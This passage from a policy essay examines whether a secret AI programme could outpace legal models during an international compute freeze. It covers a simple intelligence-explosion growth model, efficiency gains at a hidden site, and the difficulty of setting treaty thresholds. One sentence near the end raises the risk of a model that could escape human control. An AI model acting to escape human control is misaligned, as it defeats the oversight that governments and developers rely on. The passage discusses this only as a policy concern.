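*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a simple version of the mathematics. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how efficiently developers can train a model. Once AI does the research, A grows at a rate of c × A^(λ − β). Here c is a constant, λ reflects how much extra research effort helps, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next.

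If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for five doublings, a 32-fold gain, depends on λ − β. If λ − β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and all five take about 13 months. If λ and β are equal, they take just under two years. If λ − β is −0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, and all five take more than four years. Ho reports that some published estimates put λ above β and others put it below. The formula also leaves out shortages of compute and data, and a secret programme would face both.

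But during a freeze the other side has stopped, so a secret programme could get ahead through steady progress, without an accelerating process. Suppose a hidden site has 1 percent of the compute that went into the best legal model. If its researchers improve efficiency threefold a year, they could match that model in a little over four years. If they improve it tenfold a year, they would need two. After that they would be ahead, and the other government might not know it. Five years, the shorter of the terms Forsberg had in mind for the nuclear freeze, would be long enough in either case.

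The counterargument is that a small site may be unable to reach those rates. Ho cites a GPT-4.5 researcher who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Developers need big experiments to find out which ones work, and a hidden team could not run them. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this view, since much of the measured progress may have come from scaling up a few good designs. For these reasons, Ho leans against expecting a runaway acceleration but still thinks automation would speed up research. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit what even millions of AI researchers achieve.

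Compute also determines how much use a country can get from a model. A hidden site might run a few hundred copies of a model better than any legal one, while the other side runs many thousands of copies of an older model. For most economic and military work, the many older copies could easily be more useful. Their advantage would shrink if the hidden model could do something that no number of older models could, such as find a reliable way to build a still better model.

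Whether a small violation is significant depends partly on why the governments wanted the freeze. If they wanted to preserve a balance of power, they could probably tolerate a few thousand hidden chips for a while, as long as leading in AI still required large amounts of compute. They could tolerate less if AI became good at research, because a small lead could then grow before anyone found it. If they wanted to prevent a model that could escape human control, a single training run that produced one would defeat the purpose.

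The federation's analysts could give a number for what they were protecting, since they believed that 400 megatons would devastate either country. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Barnett points out that governments may discover the dangerous threshold only after someone has crossed it. A treaty can set its limit low to allow for this, but a lower limit also covers smaller training runs, which inspectors are most likely to miss.
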